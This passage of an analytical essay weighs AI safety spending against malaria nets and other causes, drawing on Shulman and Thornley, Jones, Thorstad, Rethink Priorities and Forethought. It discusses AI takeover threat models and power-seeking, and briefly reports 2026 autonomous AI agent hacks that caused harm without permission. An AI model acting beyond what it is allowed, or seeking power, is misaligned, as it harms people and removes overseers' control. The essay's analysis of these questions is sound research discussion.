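Counting the restricted future lowers the threshold by a factor of about 12,000. A tenfold error therefore hardly matters to someone who counts that future, but it could reverse the decision for someone who counts only people alive today.

The cost of saving a life is also uncertain, but much less so. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, or about $4,300 each. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that more than $1 billion saved over 100,000 lives, or roughly $10,000 each. These costs would put the threshold at 0.0029 and 0.0012 points respectively. The two figures are not independent, because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy)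 relies on GiveWell's estimates. Counting years of life rather than lives would favor the malaria charity, since nets mostly save young children. If a child gains 60 years and the average person has 40 left, the threshold rises by half, to 0.0033 points.

### What governments should pay

Governments can usually justify spending on catastrophe prevention more easily than charitable donors can, because they would rarely otherwise spend the money on something as cost-effective as malaria nets. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more of this spending, even if future generations are given no weight.

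Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, combined with his 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, give a risk of global catastrophe of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% a decade if it is spread evenly. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, an American alive today would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

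Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The itemised costs total about $320 billion, with well over nine-tenths going to pandemic defences, including a network that would monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety would cost at most about $10 billion each. They assume the whole package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

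That cut would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, based partly on how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost.

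The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world, each consistent with present evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is a judgement about plausibility, and nobody has measured the effect. If the true cut were 0.01 points, the benefit would fall to $65 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley consider it more reasonable to assume a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The benefit is then about $8 trillion, so the package would pass even if its effect were a tenth as large.

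The pandemic measures have better support because they would also help against ordinary pandemics. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Even without counting any risk of extinction, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost.

None of this shows that the foundation should buy the package. A 0.1-point cut in the risk of losing 5 billion people saves 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of US regulation but about 15 times the cost of saving a life with nets. Even a 0.5-point cut would cost $16,000 a life. The best parts of the package could save lives for much less. For example, if the AI work cost $10 billion and produced half of the 0.1-point cut, it would save lives for $4,000 each. But Shulman and Thornley don't estimate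 how much each measure contributes to the cut.

They also think that longtermism would be a bad basis for government policy, because it "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to avoid risky fields, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject this. One could object that people who have never heard of longtermism may also think extinction especially bad, because it would end everything that earlier generations built and passed on. On this view, there are positions between ignoring future people and counting everybody equally.

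Shulman and Thornley expect that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would still get most of the available reduction in existential risk, because the best measures would pass that test and later ones would add less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a combined risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other reduces it by only 0.25 points.

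The weight given to the future would still change how the money is divided. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely this century as an existential catastrophe caused by one. Nuclear work is therefore better at saving living people than at preventing extinction. With a fixed budget, a longtermist would probably move some nuclear money to AI and pandemics, unless the indirect effects of war on the AI transition were large enough to justify keeping it where it is. A longtermist would also pay for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild, although these would save hardly anybody alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges to the extent that citizens were willing to pay for them. If each American paid $5, this would provide $1.65 billion a year.

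Surveys suggest that people's concern for the future depends heavily on how they are asked about it. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

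### Jones's model of AI spending

The economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should give up to reduce the risk from AI. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of its GDP while responding to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large. Jones doesn't claim the pandemic response was the right size, so he builds a model to work out the best amount to give up.

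In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for some years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. The best split is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly the consumption it replaces. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this gives:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

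Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and Americans consume about $56,000 a year, so the value of life is roughly 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of the three is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its income on AI safety.

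The full model allows for diminishing returns. Its baseline has a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. One year's entire GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, without counting future generations. Jones also changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
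|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP achieves a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to the present population also count | 29.5% |

The best level of spending stays large under each of these changes, but a bigger change, or several together, can reduce it to zero. Jones gives the example of a 0.1% risk, and with his other baseline values the best spending already reaches zero at a risk of about 0.25%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% for the whole period to 2100, so their figure for a single decade could easily be below 0.25%.

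Jones ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main inputs. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of runs. In 33.1% of runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending could do little to reduce it. Counting future people equal in number to the present population raised the average to 18.4% and cut the proportion of runs at zero to 15%. These percentages depend on the input ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean that safety spending has a one-in-three chance of being useless.

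At least 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion is more secure than any particular percentage. No experiment shows how much risk a year's GDP would remove, and a field with a few thousand specialists could not usefully absorb $310 billion next year. The model also weighs safety against Americans' own consumption and does not compare AI, nuclear war and malaria with one another.

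### If the danger never ends

The longtermist case for AI work assumes that if humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, it will probably have a very long future. *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges this assumption. Many people who prioritize existential risk also think it is very high, perhaps 20% this century. If it stays that high, avoiding one catastrophe achieves much less than it seems, because another will probably follow soon.

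In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk, r. Getting through this century is worth v / r, which at 20% means five centuries of human life, counting this one. If a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk, its value is:

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life whether the risk per century, r, is 2% or 20%, because r cancels out. If a programme instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a high r makes it less valuable. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century when r is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when r is 20%. If life keeps improving, a high r also reduces the value of removing all of this century's risk. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Removing the risk is then worth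 50 times the first century's value when r is 2%, but only 5 times when r is 20%.

If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20% per century, the future holds about 50 billion people instead of Greaves and MacAskill's hundred trillion. Their 0.001-point cut in risk, for $1 billion, would then save 500,000 lives. That is nearly three times as many as the same money would save through bed nets, compared with about 5,500 times as many if the future holds a hundred trillion people. An advantage of three to one could easily disappear if $1 billion reduced the risk by less than they estimate.

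A pessimist can restore the larger advantage by arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk before a long period of safety. Thorstad argues that the period must be short and the later risk extremely low. In the same simple model, with a 20% risk in each dangerous century, removing all of this century's risk would be worth:

| Length of the dangerous period | If the later risk is 0.1% a century | If the later risk is 1% a century |
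|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 centuries | 20 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 83 centuries | 9 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 28 centuries | 4 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 4 centuries | 1.3 centuries |
| It never ends | 1 century | 1 century |

Longtermists give several reasons to expect humanity to be safer later. One commenter on *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* suggests that richer and cleverer societies will spend more on staying alive, until further safety costs more than it is worth. Settling other planets would protect humanity from a disaster confined to Earth, though a hostile AI could follow people there. Others reply that an AI able to do so could also protect humanity if it shared human goals. AI would then be both the largest danger and the main reason to expect safety afterwards, so the strength of this reply depends on how likely a successful transition is to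 end the other risks.

Thorstad doubts there is good reason to believe in the time of perils, but a longtermist doesn't need to be confident of it. If there is a 10% chance of one dangerous century followed by a 0.1% risk, and a 90% chance that the danger never ends, removing this century's risk is worth about 21 centuries on average, with almost all of that value coming from the 10% case.

Thorstad also identifies three errors in common calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. The first is to confuse the risk in a single century with the total risk over humanity's whole future. Cutting the total by even a millionth of a percentage point is much harder than a writer may assume. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than two in a million per century, which is extremely low. The second error is to ignore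 the other dangers that survivors would still face. The third is to assume that the population will grow to whatever number the planet, or the galaxy, could support. It might shrink instead, because people in richer societies tend to have fewer children.

Greaves and MacAskill avoid the first error because they estimate cuts in near-term risk, and they mention that the population could shrink. They could also reply that their main estimate leaves room for large mistakes. If the future were a thousand times shorter than they think and a tenth as populous, 10^24 would fall to 10^20, and AI work would still do far more good than bed nets. So the corrections matter most to someone who already gives very little weight to space settlement and digital minds.

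Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how large the AI risk is. A common argument for that risk is that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will seek it. Thorstad replies that wanting some power is very different from being willing to disempower humanity permanently to get it. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He accepts that training can give AI systems unintended goals, but argues that the known cases are far too mild to support a prediction of catastrophe. Part of his evidence is that the chatbot GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, refused to give everyone tumours for research. What a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do, and the autonomous hacks of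 2026 show that AI agents can cause serious harm without permission, though such hacks are still a long way from permanent control of humanity.

Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive priorities. By the break-even calculation, whether this changes someone's priorities depends on how much weight they give to future people. If AI risk is ten times lower than Greaves and MacAskill assumed, and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, the money would save about 8,200 living people, while spending it on nets would save 182,000. Somebody who counts a hundred trillion future people would still favour AI work by about 550 to 1. The doubts could also strengthen the case for work on other catastrophes. If they mean that humanity faces less danger in every century, its future is longer, and each percentage point of pandemic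 or nuclear risk removed now is worth more.

### Tiny probabilities

Even someone who accepts all the estimates might refuse to act on such long odds. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand will die. They call a theory that always recommends such gambles "fanatical", and consider the objection to fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

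They also report a difficulty for anyone who rejects fanaticism. A series of gambles could begin with a certain benefit, with each later gamble very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but offering a vastly larger benefit. Most people would accept each step, yet enough steps lead to a gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid that gamble, they must refuse one of the steps, turning down an arbitrarily large gain because of an arbitrarily small fall in its probability.

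At the scale of a whole society, the odds are less extreme. Suppose $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of dying while cycling about 35 miles, which people wear helmets to reduce. On the same assumptions, a $25 million grant would have a 1-in-4-million chance, and a $10,000 donation a far smaller one. The foundation could reasonably see its grant as part of a larger effort by many funders, just as voters don't expect to decide an election alone. This answers the worry about a small contribution, but it doesn't help with the main estimate of 10^24, most of which comes from futures that may never be possible.

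### Discounting

Greaves and MacAskill value a life equally whenever it occurs. If the board instead valued lives 1% less for every year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. A future with ten billion lives in every century, however long it lasted, would count for about 10 billion lives in total. Adding the 8.2 billion people now alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk by about 0.001 percentage points to do as much good as spending it on nets. That is also Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what the money would achieve, so the two options would be about equally good.

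Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, because being born later does not make somebody's suffering matter less. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate. Governments also discount because money not spent today can earn a return. That is a reason to compare a grant now with a larger one later, but not to treat future people as less important.

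The chance that humanity will not survive has the same mathematical effect as discounting. A constant 20% risk each century reduces the expected value of future lives by about 0.2% for each year further into the future. The board can therefore value all generations equally and still give distant ones less weight because they may never exist.

### Duties to people suffering now

The malaria charity could accept that AI work does more good on average and still deny that the foundation ought to fund it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore also argue that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and that option requires no serious wrongdoing and only modest sacrifices.

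In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. He also uses a puzzle about identity. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so what the foundation does affects which people will exist in the distant future. It is then hard to say that a bad choice wrongs any of them, since they would not otherwise have existed. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, and that governments clearly ought to act on climate change anyway.

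Others object that many small benefits cannot outweigh one person's urgent need. A net costs about $6, so GiveWell's figures imply roughly one life saved for every 900 nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, the AI institute's $25 million lowers each living person's risk of death by 1 in 4 million. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time would fund the nets, however many people share the smaller benefit. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton may have had a duty to fight in the Second World War, even though his fighting would have given any other individual only a tiny benefit. They admit that he was not passing over many identifiable people he could have saved instead. Karri Heikkinen finds their reply inadequate and argues that longtermists should attack the objectors' views directly instead of trying to accommodate them.

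The malaria charity doesn't quite help identifiable victims either, since nobody knows which child a particular net will save. It also reduces risk for many people, but the reduction for each person is thousands of times larger, and malaria is already killing the children's neighbours. A board that gives special weight to those facts can fund the nets without disputing any forecast about AI.

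## If advanced AI is near, is other work still worth doing?

The AI institute could raise another objection, even to a board that gives special weight to children at risk of malaria. If AI that outperforms people at nearly everything is a few years away, the nets may soon be pointless, whatever the board thinks about future generations. The objection is that AI undercuts other work, meaning it makes that work nearly worthless. AI work outweighs other work if the other work keeps its value but AI work does more good. At GiveWell's average cost, $25 million of nets saves about 4,500 lives. If the AI institute would save 10,000 on average with the same money, its work outweighs the nets. But AI undercuts the nets if it is about to end malaria anyway, because a grant for nets would then save few people, however good or bad the institute is.

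In July 2025 Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, examined three arguments for undercutting. The first is that well-behaved AI will solve the world's other problems. The second is that badly behaved AI will kill everyone whom work on those problems would help. The third is that AI will change the world so much that people should wait before working on anything else.

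### If AI solves the problem first

If the first superintelligent systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims people intend, huge numbers of copies could work on malaria day and night. Someone who starts a ten-year vaccine project now might finish long after an AI has designed a better vaccine at almost no cost.

How much value this removes depends on when a project pays off. Take the invented spread of dates from the nuclear calculation, with a 30% chance that the transition comes in 3 years, 40% in 10 and 30% in 30. Suppose each project would deliver its benefits evenly over the years shown, but that they stop once AI has solved the problem:

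| Project | When it pays off | Value kept if AI solves the problem on arrival | Value kept if that takes AI five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Years 0–3 | 100% | 100% |
| Campaign for better conditions on farms | Years 2–12 | 65% | 88% |
| New vaccine | Years 10–40 | 20% | 32% |

The vaccine helps people before the transition only if the transition is 30 years away, and then for only 20 of its 30 useful years. Since the chance of a 30-year wait is 30%, the vaccine keeps 30% × 20/30, or 20%, of its value. Nets wear out after about three years, so they keep all of their value.

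The last column assumes a five-year gap between AI's arrival and a solution. After an invention, people still have to make it reliable, build factories, find the energy to run them, get legal permission and persuade others to use it. A law-abiding AI would have to wait for permission too. The gap could be shorter, because a superintelligence might find ways around these obstacles that nobody has imagined. But it might also go wrong in ways nobody has imagined, so the possibility of a shorter gap is a poor reason to abandon work that helps now.

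The argument also applies to AI safety research, since an AI might do in a week what a safety researcher does in five years. The researcher can reply that the work has to come first, because nobody should trust an AI to make itself safe. That is a good reply, but the nuclear applicant can similarly argue that a hotline is needed to prevent a war before the transition.

People may also keep doing research that depends on facts about the physical world for a while. For example, finding out how many farmed chickens have sores on their feet requires paying people to look, which may remain cheaper than fitting every shed with sensors. Ethical limits on experiments with people would slow AI scientists too. Moral disputes may be even harder for AI to resolve, because very intelligent people have argued about them for millennia without settling them.

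Alignment doesn't guarantee that AI will try to solve a given problem. Most people buy meat from factory farms, so an AI aligned with their present preferences might make those farms larger and more profitable.

### If AI kills everyone

Someone who thinks that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone has a simple case for working on nothing else. Preventing that would be the best way to help the poor and would also protect future generations. People with very different moral views could accept this argument, which is unusual among arguments for a single priority.

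The threat reduces the value of other work, but usually by much less than it seems. Suppose a child saved by a net would otherwise live another 60 years, and AI will kill everybody in year 10 with probability p. The child gains on average:

60 × (1 − p) + 10 × p

If p is 10%, the average gain is 55 years, so the net loses 8% of its value. It loses 42% if p is 50%, and four-fifths only if p is around 95%. A good transition could instead raise the net's value. If superintelligence cured ageing, as Bostrom supposes, a child who survived until then could live another 1,400 years. Even a 10% chance of that would more than triple the average gain. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may therefore have an extra reason to keep children alive until it arrives.

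Nuclear war could also make most other work pointless, yet hardly anyone concludes that people should stop everything except preventing it. There are two reasons to treat AI differently. Many people think it is more likely to cause extinction, and the technology is still taking shape, so working on it now may be like working on nuclear risk in 1943. These reasons could justify giving AI most of the money, but they don't make other work pointless, because that work remains valuable in every future in which people survive. Some of it becomes more valuable if AI could leave people or animals alive in terrible conditions, such as a permanent dictatorship or vastly larger factory farms.

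The argument that advanced AI undercuts other work is much stronger if AI must either solve everything or kill everyone. The benefits of most other projects would then end at the transition in both cases, however likely survival is. This assumes that the transition is a single event with two possible results. It might instead be many changes over decades, reaching software companies long before rural clinics.

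In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of the three happened, and conventional armies and ordinary diplomacy stayed important even in the areas that nuclear weapons changed most. One failed prediction about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, because advanced AI, unlike a bomb, could do research. But it is a reason to doubt predictions that allow only a few extreme outcomes.

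### If AI makes today's plans obsolete

A more cautious argument is that AI could make long-term planning harder, whether its effects are good or bad. Somebody planning a 15-year reform of a country's health system has to guess what medicine will cost in 2041, which jobs will exist and who will govern. If AI could change all of these, it may be better to save money, keep options open and plan again when its effects are clearer.

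Later decisions nearly always draw on better information, so a weaker version of this argument would have supported waiting in any decade. How much AI strengthens the argument depends on the project. AI may change the best way to campaign against a poultry company, but it is less likely to change whether chickens feel pain, so research on that question should stay useful. Waiting can also lose expertise, because specialists who lose their jobs find others, and after a five-year pause there may be nobody left who knows how to restart the work. Whether to keep the work going is a separate decision from how much money to save for later.

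Another reply is that if AI is as likely to help a project as to hinder it, the present plan is still the best guess. This works only for someone who has no idea which effect is more likely. A hotline designer who expects AI to shorten the time leaders have to react, for example, should change the design.

Most AI work has the same problem. Rules written for chatbots may not fit systems that act on their own, and a safety technique for one design may fail on the next. The argument for waiting applies to the AI institute too, so the institute has to show which of its projects would help across many possible futures.

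### The objection about outweighing

Some readers objected that Rethink Priorities had answered the less important claim. They said the main case for working on AI is that AI matters so much that this work does more good, which could be true even if every other project kept its full value. Clatterbuck agreed that if AI never made other work less valuable, but work on AI always did more good, the claim about lost value would hardly matter. She doubted that this is generally so. AI might have little effect on some large opportunities outside AI and make others more valuable. A decision also depends on what other people are funding and what a person or organisation does best.

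Another reader made the moderate suggestion that AI removes between 50% and 90% of the value of other work. Clatterbuck replied that one blanket discount shouldn't replace another, because AI could also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of a decision taken now. The table of nets, farm campaigns and vaccines supports her, since under the same forecast of AI's arrival one project loses none of its value and another loses four-fifths.

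The first objection still holds for a board that can move every dollar. If AI work saves 20 times as many living people as nets do, it is the better choice whether or not the nets keep all their value. Undercutting can change the decision only when the alternatives were fairly close. For example, on Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of AI risk, $1 billion spent on AI work saves 82,000 living people, while the same amount spent on nets saves 182,000. AI work would come out ahead if the nets were discounted by more than 55%, but nets are among the projects that deserve the smallest discount.

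Undercutting matters more to people who cannot switch fields freely. A foundation whose charter restricts it to health still has to choose between nets and a vaccine, and a virologist has to choose between quick and slow projects. Another reader pointed out that these people may ask whether their present work is still useful and stop at a comforting yes, when they could be doing something much better. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* similarly warns that a commitment to general principles can become "a cover for anchoring on existing cause areas". It recommends neglected areas outside technical AI safety, and argues that people who enter them will generally do more good than extra technical safety researchers. If so, many of the projects that outweigh existing work may not be the ones the AI institute proposes.

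### A test for whether AI could solve a problem

Rethink Priorities offers a test for judging projects one at a time. The first step is to identify what success requires, which may include an invention, an affordable product, a change in the law and a change in culture. AI is most likely to help with inventions, and then with lowering costs. It is much less clear that AI can produce good laws or change what people value. The test also covers whether opponents will use AI too, and how soon the project would produce benefits.

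Suppose a project needs all four kinds of success, each independent of the others, with a 50% chance of the invention and a 60% chance of each of the other three. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 11%. If AI raises the chance of the invention to 95%, the overall chance rises to about 21%, and even a certain invention would raise it only to about 22%. Work on the law also becomes nearly twice as valuable, because there is more likely to be an invention for the law to permit. Raising the chance of legal success from 60% to 70% adds 1.8 percentage points to the overall chance without AI's help and 3.4 with it.

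Advanced AI would undercut a malaria net handed out today only if it arrived and brought malaria under control within about three years, which is much more demanding than arriving in that time. In the longer run, malaria looks fairly easy for AI to help with, because better drugs, vaccines and insecticides would all be useful and no industry profits from making the parasite resistant to them. Committing now to buy nets for the next 15 years would therefore be riskier than funding a programme that is renewed every three years.

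HIV treatment shows how little an invention can achieve by itself. The drugs already exist, but 8.9 million of the 41 million people with HIV in 2025 were not taking them. A new preventive drug, lenacapavir, requires only two injections a year. Africanews' *UN warns funding cuts threaten decades of gains in fight against AIDS* (2026) quotes Winnie Byanyima, head of the UN's HIV agency, UNAIDS, as saying that scientific breakthroughs are coinciding with "political breakdown". She blames falling European aid and a sudden American cut for the closure of many clinics.

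Rethink Priorities attributes 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030 to this political failure. Its example is HIV, but the figure covers deaths from all causes, including malaria, tuberculosis and malnutrition. It comes from a forecast of deaths if the US Agency for International Development (USAID) lost its funding, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million. The forecast extends a past statistical link between USAID funding and death rates across 133 countries, so its accuracy depends on how much of that link is causal.

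The best comparable figure for HIV is 4.1 million extra deaths over the same period (range 1.6 million to 6.6 million). Stover, Sonneveldt and colleagues (2025) reached it in *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* by averaging results from up to six HIV models in each of 55 countries, assuming that all US funding stopped and nobody replaced it. In Zambia, where US money supported 53% of HIV treatment, the share of patients on treatment would fall from 94% to 44%. They also found that restoring money for treatment but not prevention would avoid most of the deaths but still leave nearly a million more new infections.

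Other projections are higher. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* cites a projection of 4.2 to 6.3 million AIDS deaths by 2029. Collins (2026), in *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, reports a newer projection for overall aid cuts, which again counts deaths from all causes.

HIV funding fell in 2025 but did not stop completely. American funding dropped by 26%, and international funding as a whole by 18%, according to The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*. UNAIDS (2026) found that countries raised money at home to protect treatment first, while prevention and testing suffered badly. It estimates that AIDS deaths still fell, from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025.

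That is hard to reconcile with another modelled figure in *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response*, of more than 120,000 deaths from disrupted American funding by November 2025. If both were right, deaths would have fallen to about 450,000 without the disruption, a drop of 25% in one year, when the average since 2010 had been between 5% and 6%. Either the modelled figure for early deaths is too high or UNAIDS's estimate misses some of them. UNAIDS warns that its estimates do not yet capture the full effects of the cuts and that the worst may still be ahead. The exact toll is uncertain, but the example holds even if it is below 14 million, because a better drug cannot help a patient whose clinic has closed.

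**Factory farming** is harder to judge, because AI would help both sides. It might make cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, much cheaper than meat from animals. One reader of the Rethink Priorities essay thought cultured-meat factories could then spread within a couple of years if AI designed them quickly and investment was enormous. Clatterbuck conceded that building them was probably not the main obstacle. She worried more about laws against the new products and customers refusing to eat them, although a very low price might change the culture quickly. Farming companies could also use AI to cut their own costs and defend their markets. A law against a cruel farming technology would then be worth more if it passed before the industry invested in that technology.

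Control of biological materials becomes more valuable with the arrival of AI, and gains more than any other work. An attacker who wants to make a pathogen needs both knowledge and ingredients. Suppose that 5% of would-be attackers have the knowledge and half of those can get the ingredients. Then 2.5% can do both, and stricter checks that halved access to ingredients would cut this by 1.25 percentage points. If AI gave half of would-be attackers the knowledge, 25% could do both, and the same checks would cut the figure by 12.5 points. The checks would be ten times as valuable because ten times as many attackers would know how to use the ingredients. These numbers are invented, and the real gain depends on how much AI helps attackers and how easily they can get around the checks.

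### Which arrival date to plan for

The test covers how a project would fare if AI came soon, but a planner also has to decide how much attention that possibility deserves. In its January 2026 note, Forethought multiplies the probability of each arrival date by what it calls leverage, the difference that somebody's effort would make if AI arrived then. An unlikely date can therefore deserve more attention than a likely one if people could do much more about it.

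The note compares what might happen if AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. In the 2027 case, governments and most industries are no better prepared than they are now, and an American company probably leads. By 2035, today's AI has had a decade to spread through the economy, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 case. By 2045, China is about as likely to lead as the United States.

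The leverage of work on AI depends on its goal. The value of lowering the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever. The value of improving a future without a takeover, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI, is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens, because even a better constitution achieves little if AI ignores it. Each kind of work therefore makes the other more valuable.

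The note's two forecasters, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be without an AI takeover. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* defines their scale in its footnotes, where 0 is a future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best that humanity could achieve. They multiplied the chances of avoiding four failures: extreme concentration of power, some other catastrophe, rule by people with bad values, and a failure to think values through or bargain over them. For 2035, Mia's figures are 80% × 96% × 65% × 55%, or about 0.27.

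| AI fully automates its own research by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it arrives in 2045. It rates an early date lower mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power during a rapid change. It rates a late date lower mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to control more of the future. Mia's estimates contain an arithmetic error. The four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on those estimates is about 75%, not 93%.

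The two forecasters disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future will be, mostly because Will thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power. They agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates, but their estimates are not independent because they discussed the problem with each other. Both had expected the latest date to be best and changed their minds during the exercise. They describe the note as rough and consider the method more important than the figures.

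For work against takeover, the method leads to different advice for researchers and funders. If AI comes in 2027, an experienced researcher can start today in a field with few other people in it. A funder would struggle to spend billions of dollars well by then, because building organisations and training staff takes years. With more time, those organisations could grow, and funders might also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers while people can still control them. Forethought therefore thinks that direct workers should concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders on the longer end.

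Suppose a researcher could lower the takeover risk by twice as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. On Mia's estimates, the value of the work is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 for 2027 and 1 × 0.27 = 0.27 for 2035, so the researcher should concentrate on 2027 if that date is at least about two-thirds as likely as 2035. For a funder who could achieve only half as much in the 2027 case, the value for 2027 is 0.105, so the funder should concentrate on 2027 only if it is at least 2.6 times as likely as 2035. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. That forecast would be enough to justify the researcher concentrating on 2027, and it might be enough for the funder, depending on how likely the funder thinks the later dates are.

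With more time, the people working on these risks can also grow in number and wealth. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* reports that the number of people in effective altruism grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. It uses a range of 10–25% a year for the community's growth, which would make the community two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other donors would probably also be spending far more by then, leaving fewer good opportunities. The AI safety community would also have less influence if AI development moved to China or into government projects, because its contacts are now mostly in American companies.

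For work to improve the future if there is no AI takeover, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on scenarios where advanced AI arrives more than ten years from now. It expects takeover to be less likely then, because researchers will know more and change will probably be slower. For example, if the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% with an early arrival and 90% with a late one, the same improvement is worth nearly 30% more in the late case. But a later arrival could make takeover more likely if today's AI is unusually safe. Current systems learn from human writing, which gives them a good grasp of human values, while a later kind of AI might learn mostly by winning games or completing tasks.

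### Which projects gain and which lose

Shorter timelines most reduce the value of slow projects whose results AI could soon match or make irrelevant. These include the ten-year vaccine programme and many projects on AI itself. Forethought's examples are outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior offices who might later reach senior ones, and building up AI safety research in China. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, the students will still be studying and the politicians will still be in junior offices.

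Projects that produce results quickly keep most of their value if advanced AI is near, whether or not they relate to AI. This year, a bed net can protect a child and HIV treatment can keep a patient alive. Other uses of the money may become more attractive, but the child and the patient benefit just as much.

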